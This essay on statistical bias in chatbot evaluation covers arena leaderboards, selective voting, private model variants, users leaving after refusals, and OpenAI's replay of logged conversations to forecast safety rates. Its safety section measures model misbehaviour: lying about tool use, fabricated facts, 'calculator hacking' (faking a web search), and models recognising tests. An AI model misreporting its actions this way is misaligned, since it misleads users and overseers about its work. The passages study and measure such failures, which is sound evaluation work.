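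The chatbot leads the leaderboard but loses in actual use, even though every vote is honest and the pairing is random. Post-stratification corrects this if the developer knows the real mix of uses. Each coding vote gets a weight of 0.2/0.6, or one third, and every other vote gets a weight of 0.8/0.4, or 2. By Kish's formula, 1,000 votes weighted this way are as precise as 600 equally weighted ones. A company with a different mix of uses needs a leaderboard with different weights.

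The correction assumes that coding prompts on the site resemble coding prompts at work. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt this. Arena's users lean toward developers, who may submit disproportionately many puzzles and trick questions, such as how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, so the votes include no prompts with longer files pasted in, and weighting cannot correct for their absence. On compar:IA, users know that the site may publish their prompts, so Termignon and colleagues expect few confidential or work-related ones.

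### Comparisons that nobody votes on

compar:IA's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists 410,000 conversations, 149,000 votes on whole conversations and 92,800 reactions to single messages. According to compar:IA's description of the data, the votes file covers conversations without any message reactions. So 36% of conversations ended with a vote. If every reaction came from a different conversation, another 23% had some other feedback. Somewhere between 41% and 64% therefore had neither. These shares are approximate, because the site had updated the conversations and the votes nine days apart.

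The share of comparisons without a vote is probably much higher on Arena. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 3 million votes and "tens of millions" of pairings shown to users. If that means at least 20 million pairings, roughly 15% or fewer received a vote. At 15%, if nothing is known about the comparisons without votes, a model that won 60% of its votes could have won anywhere from 9% to 94% of all its comparisons.

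The truth is unlikely to be near either extreme, but voting rates could still affect the ranking. Let vᵢ be the probability that a user who prefers model i's answer goes on to vote. By the same reasoning as for thumbs ratings, the odds that i beats j among the votes are

(vᵢ / vⱼ) × e^(θᵢ − θⱼ) = e^((θᵢ + log vᵢ) − (θⱼ + log vⱼ))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with log v added to each score. If users prefer each of two models equally often, but vote 40% of the time when they prefer the first and 30% when they prefer the second, the first wins 57% of the votes and leads by 50 points. The model fits these votes as well as it would fit unbiased ones, so a good fit is no evidence that selection is ignorable. Hiding the names prevents v from depending on a brand, but v can still depend on the answers. A user may see at once that a neatly laid-out answer is better and vote, but give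 up before finishing two long answers.

Zilinskas and colleagues added differences in formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula and found that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning. They suggest that voters may be swayed by appearance, or that better answers may tend to be better laid out. Selective voting is a third possible explanation, because the same 19% would appear if voters had no preference for bold text but were 19% more likely to vote when they preferred the bolder answer.

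Compar:IA's leaderboard adjusts for length and formatting by default. In July 2026 the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. Whether this improves the ranking is unclear. In the study's data, adjusting for formatting did not bring the ranking closer to any of seven capability benchmarks, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

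Zilinskas and colleagues dropped the conversations without a decisive vote, so their results do not show how voted conversations differ from the rest. They found that 89% of votes came after a single prompt, and that 11% of the conversations continued after the vote. Since compar:IA publishes conversations with and without votes, a researcher could compare their topics, lengths and models, then reweight the votes to match all conversations, which would correct for ignorable selection. To learn which answers the users who didn't vote preferred, the researcher would have to ask a random sample of them.

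### How few votes can change the leader

Small biases matter because the top models are often close. By the formula above, a five-point lead comes entirely from selective voting if users who prefer the leading model are 3% more likely to vote than those who prefer its rival.

Huang and colleagues tested this fragility differently, by looking for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the ranking. Trying every set would take far too long, so their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes, and recalculates the scores to check that the order has changed. On Chatbot Arena, removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, replaced the top model. The method can miss smaller sets that would also work, so the true minimum may be lower.

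This is a worst case, since losing three random votes in 100,000 would almost never change the ranking. The result mostly reflects how close the leading scores were, so little would be lost by treating the top two models as tied. Rankings from MT-bench, which used expert annotators and carefully constructed prompts, were notably harder to overturn.

### Private variants and unequal sampling

Singh and colleagues used data on 2 million battles to examine which models enter the arena and how often it shows them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They found that Arena let some companies test several unreleased versions of a model, then publish only the one they preferred. They identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google that were tested between January and March 2025.

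Choosing the highest of several noisy scores produces a score that is too high on average, but the size of the gain is disputed. The paper's summary of its simulation reports a gain of about 100 points for ten variants, while its main text reports about 50 points for twenty. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical rebuttal, objects that the simulation draws scores from a bell curve, so the result depends entirely on the curve's assumed width. The rebuttal's own simulation, which used identical variants, found a gain about a tenth as large.

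The rebuttal's arithmetic is correct. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the 20 variants are identical, their scores differ only because the number of votes is limited. Picking the highest score then adds about 19 points when the margin of error is 20 points, and about 5 when it is 5. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the 17-point gap.

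But companies have little reason to test identical copies. If 20 variants really differ, with a standard deviation of 25 points, choosing the best gains about 47 points, and new votes will not remove that gain because Arena's voters do prefer the released model. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1,097 and 1,059. Whether such a gain is a distortion depends on whether Arena's voters and prompts represent the people the model is for. Arena's operators see it as a benefit. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, they said that helping models suit "millions of people's preferences" is "a positive thing".

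The version on the leaderboard may also differ from the one the public gets. In April 2025, the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Models also appeared at very different rates. Individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles on their busiest days, while the highest daily rate for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. As explained above, this doesn't necessarily bias the scores, but it gives some companies far more prompts to learn from. To measure how much such data help, Singh and colleagues trained a small model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on a set of Arena prompts, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. Its score on MMLU,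 a general test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

Retiring models can bias scores when the prompts change. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had all but stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, though its code listed only 47 as retired. The mix of prompts also changed, with the share in Russian rising from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. If Arena retired the chatbot in the coding example when coding made up 20% of votes, the chatbot would stay 14 points behind its rival. If Arena kept it until coding reached 60%, votes from that period would put it 28 points ahead.

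In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena promised to mark retired models and to state explicitly that every company may test several variants. It also argued that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. Under *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena now marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after release. This deals with scores that were high by chance, but not with variants chosen to suit Arena's voters. Arena's April 2026 policy still allows multiple variants and guarantees only that at least 20% of battles will be between public models.

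### Voters who become harder to please

Voters can change while the models stay the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only models with fixed versions and compared each pair of models with itself over time, so the arrival of better or worse models could not affect the trend. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

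Harder prompts explain little of this rise. It was 1.63 points a month after controlling for language, subject and difficulty, and 1.30 points on easy English prompts alone. It also appeared in periods when the site's design did not change, and among models whose answers stayed the same length, which suggests that nobody had changed how those models ran.

Chen and colleagues tracked individual voters by network address to separate a change in who votes from a change in how people judge.

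| Votes compared, always on the same pair of models | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|
| All votes | 1.71 points |
| The same voter over at least a month | 1.90 points |
| The same voter judging the same pair again, over a month later | 2.30 points |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 points |

The two rows for returning voters show a rise, so the change cannot be due only to harsher people replacing lenient ones. The last row shows that later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones. They may have grown used to better AI elsewhere, or they may have been different kinds of people. The separation between returning voters and newcomers is imperfect because people at a school or an office can share one network address.

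Selective voting could also contribute. The log contains only comparisons that received a vote, so the share of "both are bad" would rise if people kept voting after two bad answers but voted less often after good ones. To produce the whole increase from 15.5% to 23.3%, the voting rate after two bad answers, relative to the rate after other pairs, would have to grow by a factor of about 1.7. That is a large change, but conceivable if people are losing curiosity about the site. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they see only people who chose to vote. Compar:IA's data could show whether the overall voting rate changed, but without user identifiers they could not show whether the same people had changed how often they voted.

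Choices between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes did not change on average, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a percentage point a month. A leaderboard built on comparisons is therefore fairly safe from this drift, but an absolute measure can be badly misleading. A typical model on Arena in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting ties as half. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, so a developer who tracked only that share would have seen no progress.

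Chen and colleagues also tested a way to correct for the monthly drift. For each of 18 frequently judged models, they measured the drift using only pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the model's results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The correction measures voters' current habits instead of relying on ρ or κ from an earlier period.

A chatbot developer could do something similar with thumbs ratings by keeping an old model in service for a small random share of conversations. Suppose the redesigned button that lowered κ from 4 to 3 launches with a new model. If an earlier audit sample showed how many users the old model satisfies, the developer can infer the new κ from the old model's latest ratings and use it to correct the new model's ratings. This assumes κ is the same for both models. If users have become harder to please since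 the audit, the corrected figure describes how the new model would have done by users' standards at the time of the audit.

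## Refusals and the conversations that end early

Arena visitors choose whether to vote after reading two answers. Users of an ordinary chatbot similarly choose after every answer whether to write another message or leave. If refusals and slow answers drive some users away, the model's behaviour affects which conversations have later turns to study.

Kireyev (2026) measured this effect for refusals in *RAW* (Refusal Aversion in the Wild). Models mostly refuse risky requests, and people who make such requests often leave early anyway, so simply comparing users who got a refusal with users who got an answer would be misleading. In logs of Koala-13b, an open model from 2023, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal. After Kireyev adjusted for what they had asked, the gap was 3 points.

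### Requests that a model sometimes refuses

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in another. In the logs of GPT-4 Turbo, ten conversations began with the same request for a cartoon episode in which one character hypnotises another. The model refused nine times and complied once. If such differences are due only to chance, comparing the conversations is like running a small randomised experiment.

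Kireyev kept conversations whose opening prompt scored above 0.01 for risk on OpenAI's moderation tool, because refusals are concentrated there. A language model judged whether the first answer was a refusal, and the outcome was whether the user sent a second message. Kireyev then matched each refused prompt with an answered one that had a similar risk score and embedding (a list of numbers representing the prompt's meaning). Many pairs were nearly identical, but others were looser, such as a request for something "bad" to say when cursing at neighbours and one for something "harmful" to say when destroying someone's house.

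Matching discards refusals that have no close match, so Kireyev's main estimate is doubly robust and uses all the risky conversations. Let m be the predicted chance that a user would continue after an ordinary answer, e the predicted chance of a refusal, and n the number of refusals. Y is 1 if the user continued and 0 otherwise.

effect = (1/n) × [Σ over refusals (Y − m) − Σ over answers (Y − m) × e/(1 − e)]

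One of the nine users whose cartoon request the model refused had a predicted 29% chance of continuing if the model had answered. That user left, which adds −0.29 to the first sum. The user whose request the model answered also left, despite a predicted 37% chance of continuing. The second sum uses prediction errors like this one to correct the predictions, with the most weight on prompts the model usually refuses.

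### How many users leave

Kireyev applied the method to 19 model-dataset combinations, covering 15 models in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Thirteen combinations had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of those, refusals clearly reduced the share of users who continued, by 3 to 17 percentage points.

| Model | Dates of the logs | Change in share continuing | 95% interval | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
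| GPT-4, March 2023 version | April–June 2023 | −17.4 points | −28.3 to −6.5 | 51% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 version | November 2023–March 2024 | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 | 49% |
| Vicuna-33b | April–August 2023 | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 | 40% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 version | January–May 2024 | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 | 32% |
| GPT-4o, general sample | August–October 2024 | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 | 42% |
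| Vicuna-13b | April–August 2023 | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 | 24% |
| GPT-4o, risky sample | August–November 2024 | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 | 29% |

The other six estimates were consistent with no effect. When Kireyev relabelled the refusals with a different classifier, all seven losses remained, but the one for Vicuna-13b was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Most of the logs come from models from 2023 and 2024. The newest model in the main results, GPT-4.1 mini, has logs from April to July 2025 and an estimate of −0.2 points. The results show that refusals can drive users away, but they are a poor guide to how many users leave a current product because of refusals.

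Leaving a conversation is also different from leaving the chatbot. In one matched pair, the same prompt came from the same network address twice in a month, and the conversation ended after the refusal but continued after the answer. In the three largest samples, the two conversations shared an address in 77% to 84% of matched pairs. Some of these users may have started a new conversation to try again, which counts as a departure in the data. Pairing only different users made the estimated loss for GPT-4 Turbo larger, but the prompts were less alike, and the pairs still didn't show who had restarted elsewhere. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) avoids this problem by measuring the time until a user's next request to a voice assistant. The distinction matters less for a study of later turns, because an abandoned conversation has none, whether or not the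 user starts another.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Kireyev's estimates rely on the assumption that nothing outside the embedding and the risk score affects both refusal and continuation. Jailbreak wording, which is meant to get around a model's safety rules, could violate this assumption if the model reacts to it, the embedding does not capture it, and the people who use it tend to leave early. This possibility can't be ruled out from the logs, so a sensitivity analysis is used to calculate how strong such a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the result.

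Kireyev used a method that the statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed for matched pairs. Without a hidden cause, either conversation in a pair was equally likely to be the one that got the refusal. The method allows for a hidden cause that makes one conversation's odds of refusal up to Γ times its partner's. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the chance that a given conversation in the pair got the refusal is then between 1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ), or between 25% and 75% when Γ is 3.

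Suppose that exactly one user continued in each of 100 pairs, and in 80 of them it was the user who got an answer. If refusals had no effect and either user in a pair was equally likely to be refused, a split this uneven would almost never happen. But if a hidden cause made refusals go to the user who was going to leave anyway 72% of the time, a split of 80 or more would occur about 5% of the time. A chance of 72% corresponds to a Γ of about 2.6, so a hidden cause would have to be roughly that strong or stronger to plausibly explain the finding.

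*Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (Lin, Fogarty and Xu, 2026) reports a Γ of 5.6 for a classic study of smoking and lung cancer. This is a worst case because it assumes that in every pair where only one man died of lung cancer, he had the hidden trait and his partner did not. If everyone's chance of having the trait is between 10% and 90%, Γ rises to 14.5.

Kireyev treats a Γ above 3 as strong evidence and finds it in six of the 13 combinations. But the main estimate is indistinguishable from zero for two of those six, Koala-13b and GPT-4o mini on general traffic. They passed the threshold only when Kireyev matched on the risk score alone, a method that paired a request for code "to destroy world" with a medical exam question. A high Γ does little to support a result if the matching left obvious differences in place. Zhang and Small (2026) give a famous example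 in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*. Terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C lived about 160 days longer than apparently similar patients, but the comparison ignored the stage of their disease, and randomised trials later found no effect.

Zhang and Small also describe a check that uses only the published interval. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, the end of the interval nearest zero is −7.1. The interval would include zero only if hidden differences made the users who got refusals at least 7.1 points less likely to continue, even if the model had answered them. For GPT-4o's risky sample, 1.5 points would be enough. Adjusting for the prompt moved the Koala-13b estimate by 18 points, so a leftover difference of 1.5 points is plausible.

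### Slow answers

Waiting also drives users away, though less strongly. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied 324,029 conversations on compar:IA. Doubling the wait for the first pair of answers lowered the chance of a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23%. Most of this drop occurred in the slowest fifth of conversations.

Hard questions can take longer to answer and may also affect whether people continue. To separate the effect of waiting from the effect of difficulty, Chen and colleagues used congestion, measured by how slowly the same model was answering other visitors that day. This gave a similar estimate with a wide margin of error. In a set of 4.4 million WildChat replies, slower replies also made users less likely to continue. Refusals are usually short and arrive quickly, so waiting is unlikely to explain why they end conversations.

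The resulting distortion is small. If half of all conversations had twice the usual wait, they would make up 48.6% of those that continued. A developer can also correct for the distortion fairly easily, because the logs record response times.

### What later turns leave out

Suppose a model refuses 100 of 1,000 first requests, and 50% of users send a second message after an answer but 40% do after a refusal. The conversations that continue then include 450 that began with an answer and 40 that began with a refusal, so the share that began with a refusal falls from 10% to 8.2%. The odds identity for ratings gives the same result, since it multiplies the original odds of a refusal, 1 to 9, by the ratio of the continuation rates, 0.4/0.5.

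The loss can be larger in real logs. In the GPT-4 Turbo sample from November 2023 to March 2024, the model refused 16% of first requests. Kireyev's figures imply that about 14% of those users continued the conversation, that 28% would have continued if the model had answered, and that about 38% of the other users continued. Conversations that began with a refusal therefore made up only about 7% of those that continued. Had the model answered those requests, their share would have been about 12%.

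The bias is worse when the outcome under study is concentrated among the people who leave. In the example of 1,000 conversations, suppose a refusal upsets 60 of the 100 users who get one, and nobody else is upset. If only 6 of the upset users stay, along with 34 of the other 40, the continuation rate after a refusal is still 40%. A researcher who looked only at the remaining conversations would find 6 upset users in 490, or 1.2%, when the true share is 6%.

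More users leave with each turn of a conversation. WildChat users continued after 17.6% of first replies and 73.5% of later ones. If the later rate is the same at every turn, only about 7% of conversations reach a fifth user message. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) studies how requests develop by following a fixed set of conversations with at least five user turns. Using the same conversations throughout avoids mistaking users' departures for changes in behaviour, but the results describe only people who stay that long.

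*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, avoids dropout in one experiment by having a language model play a user who never leaves. When a chatbot broke one of the benchmark's rules in its first answer, it broke the same rule about 68% of the time at each of the next three turns. The experiment shows what would happen if users stayed, but it doesn't measure how many would.

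### Weighting by the chance of continuing

Panel surveys, which interview the same people repeatedly, face the same problem. One American election panel lost 36% of its members in less than a year (Deng, Hillygus and colleagues, 2013, *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies*). A common remedy is inverse propensity weighting, which weights each remaining member by the inverse of their estimated probability of still taking part. *Whose education matters for later-life health trajectories?*, a study using a Chinese panel, estimated those probabilities partly from members' depression scores and difficulties with daily tasks at the previous interview.

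In the chatbot example, each conversation that continues after an answer gets a weight of 1/0.5, or 2, and each that continues after a refusal gets 1/0.4, or 2.5. The 450 conversations that continued after an answer then represent 900, and the 40 that continued after a refusal represent 100, which restores the original proportions. For later turns, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of continuing at each turn. If 70% of the 40 users who continued after a refusal also send a third message, the probability of reaching that message is 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.28, and the weight is 1/0.28, or about 3.6.

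Deng and colleagues point out that such weights assume selection is ignorable. Here, that means upset users are as likely as other users to stay after a refusal. The table shows what happens when they are not. The true share of upset users is 6% in every row.

| Behaviour after a refusal | Upset users who stay | Others who stay | Upset share, unweighted | Upset share, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
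| Being upset makes no difference | 24 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 4.9% | 6.0% |
| Upset users mostly leave | 6 of 60 | 34 of 40 | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Upset users mostly persist | 36 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 7.3% | 9.0% |

When upset users persist, weighting makes the estimate worse, because it treats everyone who left as if they resembled the people who kept trying.

Kireyev found persistent users in the GPT-3.5 Turbo logs, where refusals seemed to raise continuation by 8.2 points, though the interval ran from −5.9 to 22.2. After a refusal, 41% of the users' second messages were empty. An empty message made the model try again, and it often produced the content it had refused. Of the other messages, 78% repeated or escalated the request. A developer who used weighted data to estimate how often the model eventually complies would probably overestimate it, since many of the people who left would not have pushed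 as hard.

*Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) gives a way to allow for such differences. The analyst chooses a limit, Λ, on the factor by which anyone's true odds of staying can differ from the estimated odds. In the middle row of the table, the estimated chance of staying after a refusal is 40%. With Λ at 2, an upset user's chance could be as low as 25%, so each of the six who stayed could stand for four people. That raises the estimate to 2.4%, still well below 6%, because the upset users' real odds of staying are a sixth of the estimated odds.

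Some questions do not need weights. Metten, Costet and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse probability weighting to handle attrition in cohort studies*, simulated medical studies in which about 40% of participants dropped out, and estimated the relationship between an exposure and a later outcome rather than the average outcome. Weighted and unweighted regressions were about equally biased, and the weighted ones were less precise.

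### Asking the people who left

Many panel surveys also draw a new random sample at a later wave, called a refreshment sample. Franguridi, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Raking for Estimation and Inference in Panel Models with Nonignorable Attrition*, illustrate the need for one with household income. Families whose main earner loses a job may be more likely to move and drop out, which would make the panel overestimate income growth. A new random sample can include such families.

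The refreshment sample does not remove the need for assumptions. With a yes-or-no question asked in two waves, there are eight combinations of first answer, second answer and whether the person stays. Deng and colleagues show that the panel and the refreshment sample together supply only seven constraints. A standard way to supply the missing constraint is to assume that the effect of each answer on dropout does not depend on the other answer.

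A chatbot developer can do the equivalent by asking randomly chosen users, including those who left, how their conversation went. If most of them replied, their answers would show how many users were upset.

A survey cannot recover the later turns of a conversation that ended early, because those turns never happened, whereas a family that leaves a panel still has an income to measure. Weighting later turns therefore estimates how the model would have behaved if everyone had stayed. A developer who wants to know how many harmful answers users actually received does not need weights for dropout, because that count includes only answers the model gave.

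## Safety rates estimated from logged conversations

Before a model is released, the developer has no user conversations with it in which to count harmful answers. One solution is to take logged conversations with an older model and see how the new one would have replied. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call this deployment simulation and test it on OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

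### Replaying old conversations

The method starts with a uniform random sample of messages that users sent to the older model. For each one, OpenAI cuts off the conversation after that message and has the new model write the next answer. Automated graders then check the answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or sexual material, and nine concern conduct, such as inventing a tool's output. The share of answers with a given misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.

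Estimates from logged conversations don't depend on users' response propensity, because nobody has to rate or report anything. The older model still affects the sample somewhat, because a user who left after a refusal has no later messages to sample.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. They compared the forecasts for the last three models with the rates in real traffic after release. The same graders produced both sets of figures, so if they missed half of all cases, the forecasts could look accurate even though both figures were half the true rate.

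### Prompts that caused trouble before

OpenAI's standard test set, Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. It shows whether known failures persist, but it is a poor guide to how often failures occur because its prompts were selected by outcome. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of the challenging prompts about sexual content, while graders found disallowed sexual content in 0.11% of answers in ordinary traffic.

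A test set built from an old model's failures can also show an improvement when the new model fails more often in real use. Suppose the old model fails on 100 of 100,000 prompts, and those 100 become the test set. The new model fails on only 30 of them, but also on 120 prompts that the old model handled well. The failure rate on the test set drops from 100% to 30%, while the rate in real use rises from 100 to 150 per 100,000.

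Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with Challenging Prompts on nine kinds of harmful content over three releases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

Three of the test set's six misses concerned extremism. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to the test set's extremism prompts, so it predicted no change each time, although the real rate rose, fell and rose again. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the test set in 7. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the test set in 16. The simulation seems better, but the evidence for a large advantage comes from a few cases.

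A model may also behave differently if it can recognise a test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all of those from traditional tests. Challenging Prompts should be less affected than most test sets because its prompts come from real users.

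### Assuming that nothing changes

A developer can also forecast without simulation by assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had registered the prediction that their simulation would beat this baseline for GPT-5.4, but it did not. Although the simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, its average score was slightly worse.

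The score penalises a forecast according to how improbable the observed count was under it, so common misbehaviours affect the score most, and three of them largely decided the result.

| Rate per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2, real traffic | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

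The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which the no-change baseline could not do. For the other two, it predicted a large fall, but the rate rose.

For all 20 kinds together, the published rates imply a median error of about 1.5-fold with either method. (Forecasting 10 or 40 when the true rate is 20 would be a twofold error.) The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 comparisons where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it had changed less. A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, but those that do are the main reason to make a forecast.

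Williams and colleagues registered their first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved their pipeline and registered a second set on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use but a day before they first looked at the outcomes. After looking, they corrected two errors in the baselines, and both corrections reduced the simulation's advantage. They therefore do not treat the simulation's better average score against Challenging Prompts as a confirmed prediction, despite a p-value of 0.047.

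### The miss on calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before that model's release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, and they ran the audit after the release.

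The forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. Chance cannot explain this error, because 200,000 answers would contain about 70 cases at the real rate and three or four at the forecast rate.

Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 to find the source of such errors. This replay uses the same model and conversations as real use, so any difference in rates comes from the simulated environment. The original forecast used GPT-5.2's conversations, so any difference between it and this replay comes from the change in conversations.

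Suppose the forecast from old conversations is 10 per 100,000, the replay of new conversations gives 12, and the real rate is 30. The change in conversations accounts for a factor of 1.2 and the environment for a factor of 2.5, which multiply to the total error, a factor of 3. One factor can also be above 1 and the other below 1, so that they partly cancel.

In the real data, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated answers with different software from the software used for real traffic, a problem they have since fixed. Selection, meaning differences between old and new conversations, mattered less. The environment works more like measurement error because it changes the answer under study, and reweighting conversations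 would not correct it.

Tools make the environment hard to copy. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send network requests, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses, working from about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used its coding agent, Codex. When another model compared real sessions with simulated ones, it initially mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood then, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. But the sample covered only sessions for which OpenAI had the complete code, so it may not represent the rest of its staff's work.

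### Conversations outside the sample

The 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations are a sample of only part of OpenAI's traffic. Williams and colleagues left out:

- users who do not allow OpenAI to train on their data
- Temporary Chats
- conversations with file attachments
- ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's own employees
- Codex, and the API through which other companies' software uses the models

They say their estimates best represent the traffic left after exclusions. They checked the forecasts against real traffic with the same exclusions, so an accurate forecast is no evidence that the excluded conversations resemble the rest. The split between environment and conversations has the same limitation. The random sample of Claude conversations had a similar one, since it covered only consumer accounts.

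The possible effect is easy to calculate. Let r be the measured rate, e the excluded share of traffic, and k the rate in excluded traffic divided by r. The rate for all traffic is then

r × (1 − e) + k × r × e = r × (1 + e(k − 1))

If a quarter of traffic is excluded and misbehavior is five times as common there as in the rest, a measured rate of 10 per 100,000 means a true rate of 20 per 100,000 across all traffic. OpenAI has not published the excluded share (e) or the ratio of the two rates (k), so the table shows a range of invented values.

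| Share of traffic excluded | No misbehaviour in excluded traffic | Twice the measured rate | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 11 | 14 | 19 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 12.5 | 20 | 32.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 15 | 30 | 55 |

Without any assumption about k, the worst-case upper bound is too high to be useful. If a quarter of traffic is excluded, every answer in it could be bad, and the true rate could be as high as 25,000 per 100,000.

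k could plausibly be on either side of 1. People may choose a Temporary Chat for subjects they would rather not leave on record, and files give a model more chances to misreport what it has read. Enterprise traffic may consist largely of routine work. k probably also differs between kinds of misbehaviour, so one adjustment would not suit all 20.

Comparisons between models are more reliable. If k and e are the same for the old and new model, the exclusions multiply both rates by the same factor, so the forecast is still correct about the direction and relative size of a change. A constant κ similarly leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. The comparison fails if the new model is worse mainly in excluded conversations, for example because it handles files badly.

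The exclusion of conversations with files is the easiest to investigate. Williams and colleagues attribute it to technical limits of their pipeline, so OpenAI could grade a random sample of these conversations from users who allow training. To grade conversations from users who have refused training, it would have to ask permission, and those who agreed might differ from those who did not.

### Failures too rare for a random sample

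Simple random sampling is inefficient for rare events. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages.

Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it, which is inverse propensity weighting. The method has a great advantage here over its use on thumbs ratings because the developer sets the propensities and therefore knows them.

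Suppose a classifier flags 100,000 of ten million logged conversations as risky. The developer replays all of these and a random 100,000 of the other 9.9 million, and finds 50 failures among the flagged conversations and one among the unflagged. Each flagged conversation has a weight of 1, and each sampled unflagged conversation has a weight of 99. The estimate is 50 + 99 = 149 failures in ten million, or about 1.5 per 100,000. Without weights, the estimate would be 25.5 per 100,000.

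The estimate is still imprecise because two-thirds of it comes from the single failure among unflagged conversations, but it is unbiased even if the classifier is poor. Challenging Prompts cannot be corrected this way because nobody knows the probability that a given prompt was included in the set.

Selected test sets remain useful for severe failures, which a developer needs to find however rare they are. OpenAI still uses them. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results for challenging prompts and forecasts from simulated Codex traffic. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, adds a hallucination test on cases users flagged. Such a test can only include errors that users noticed and reported.

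### WildChat as a substitute

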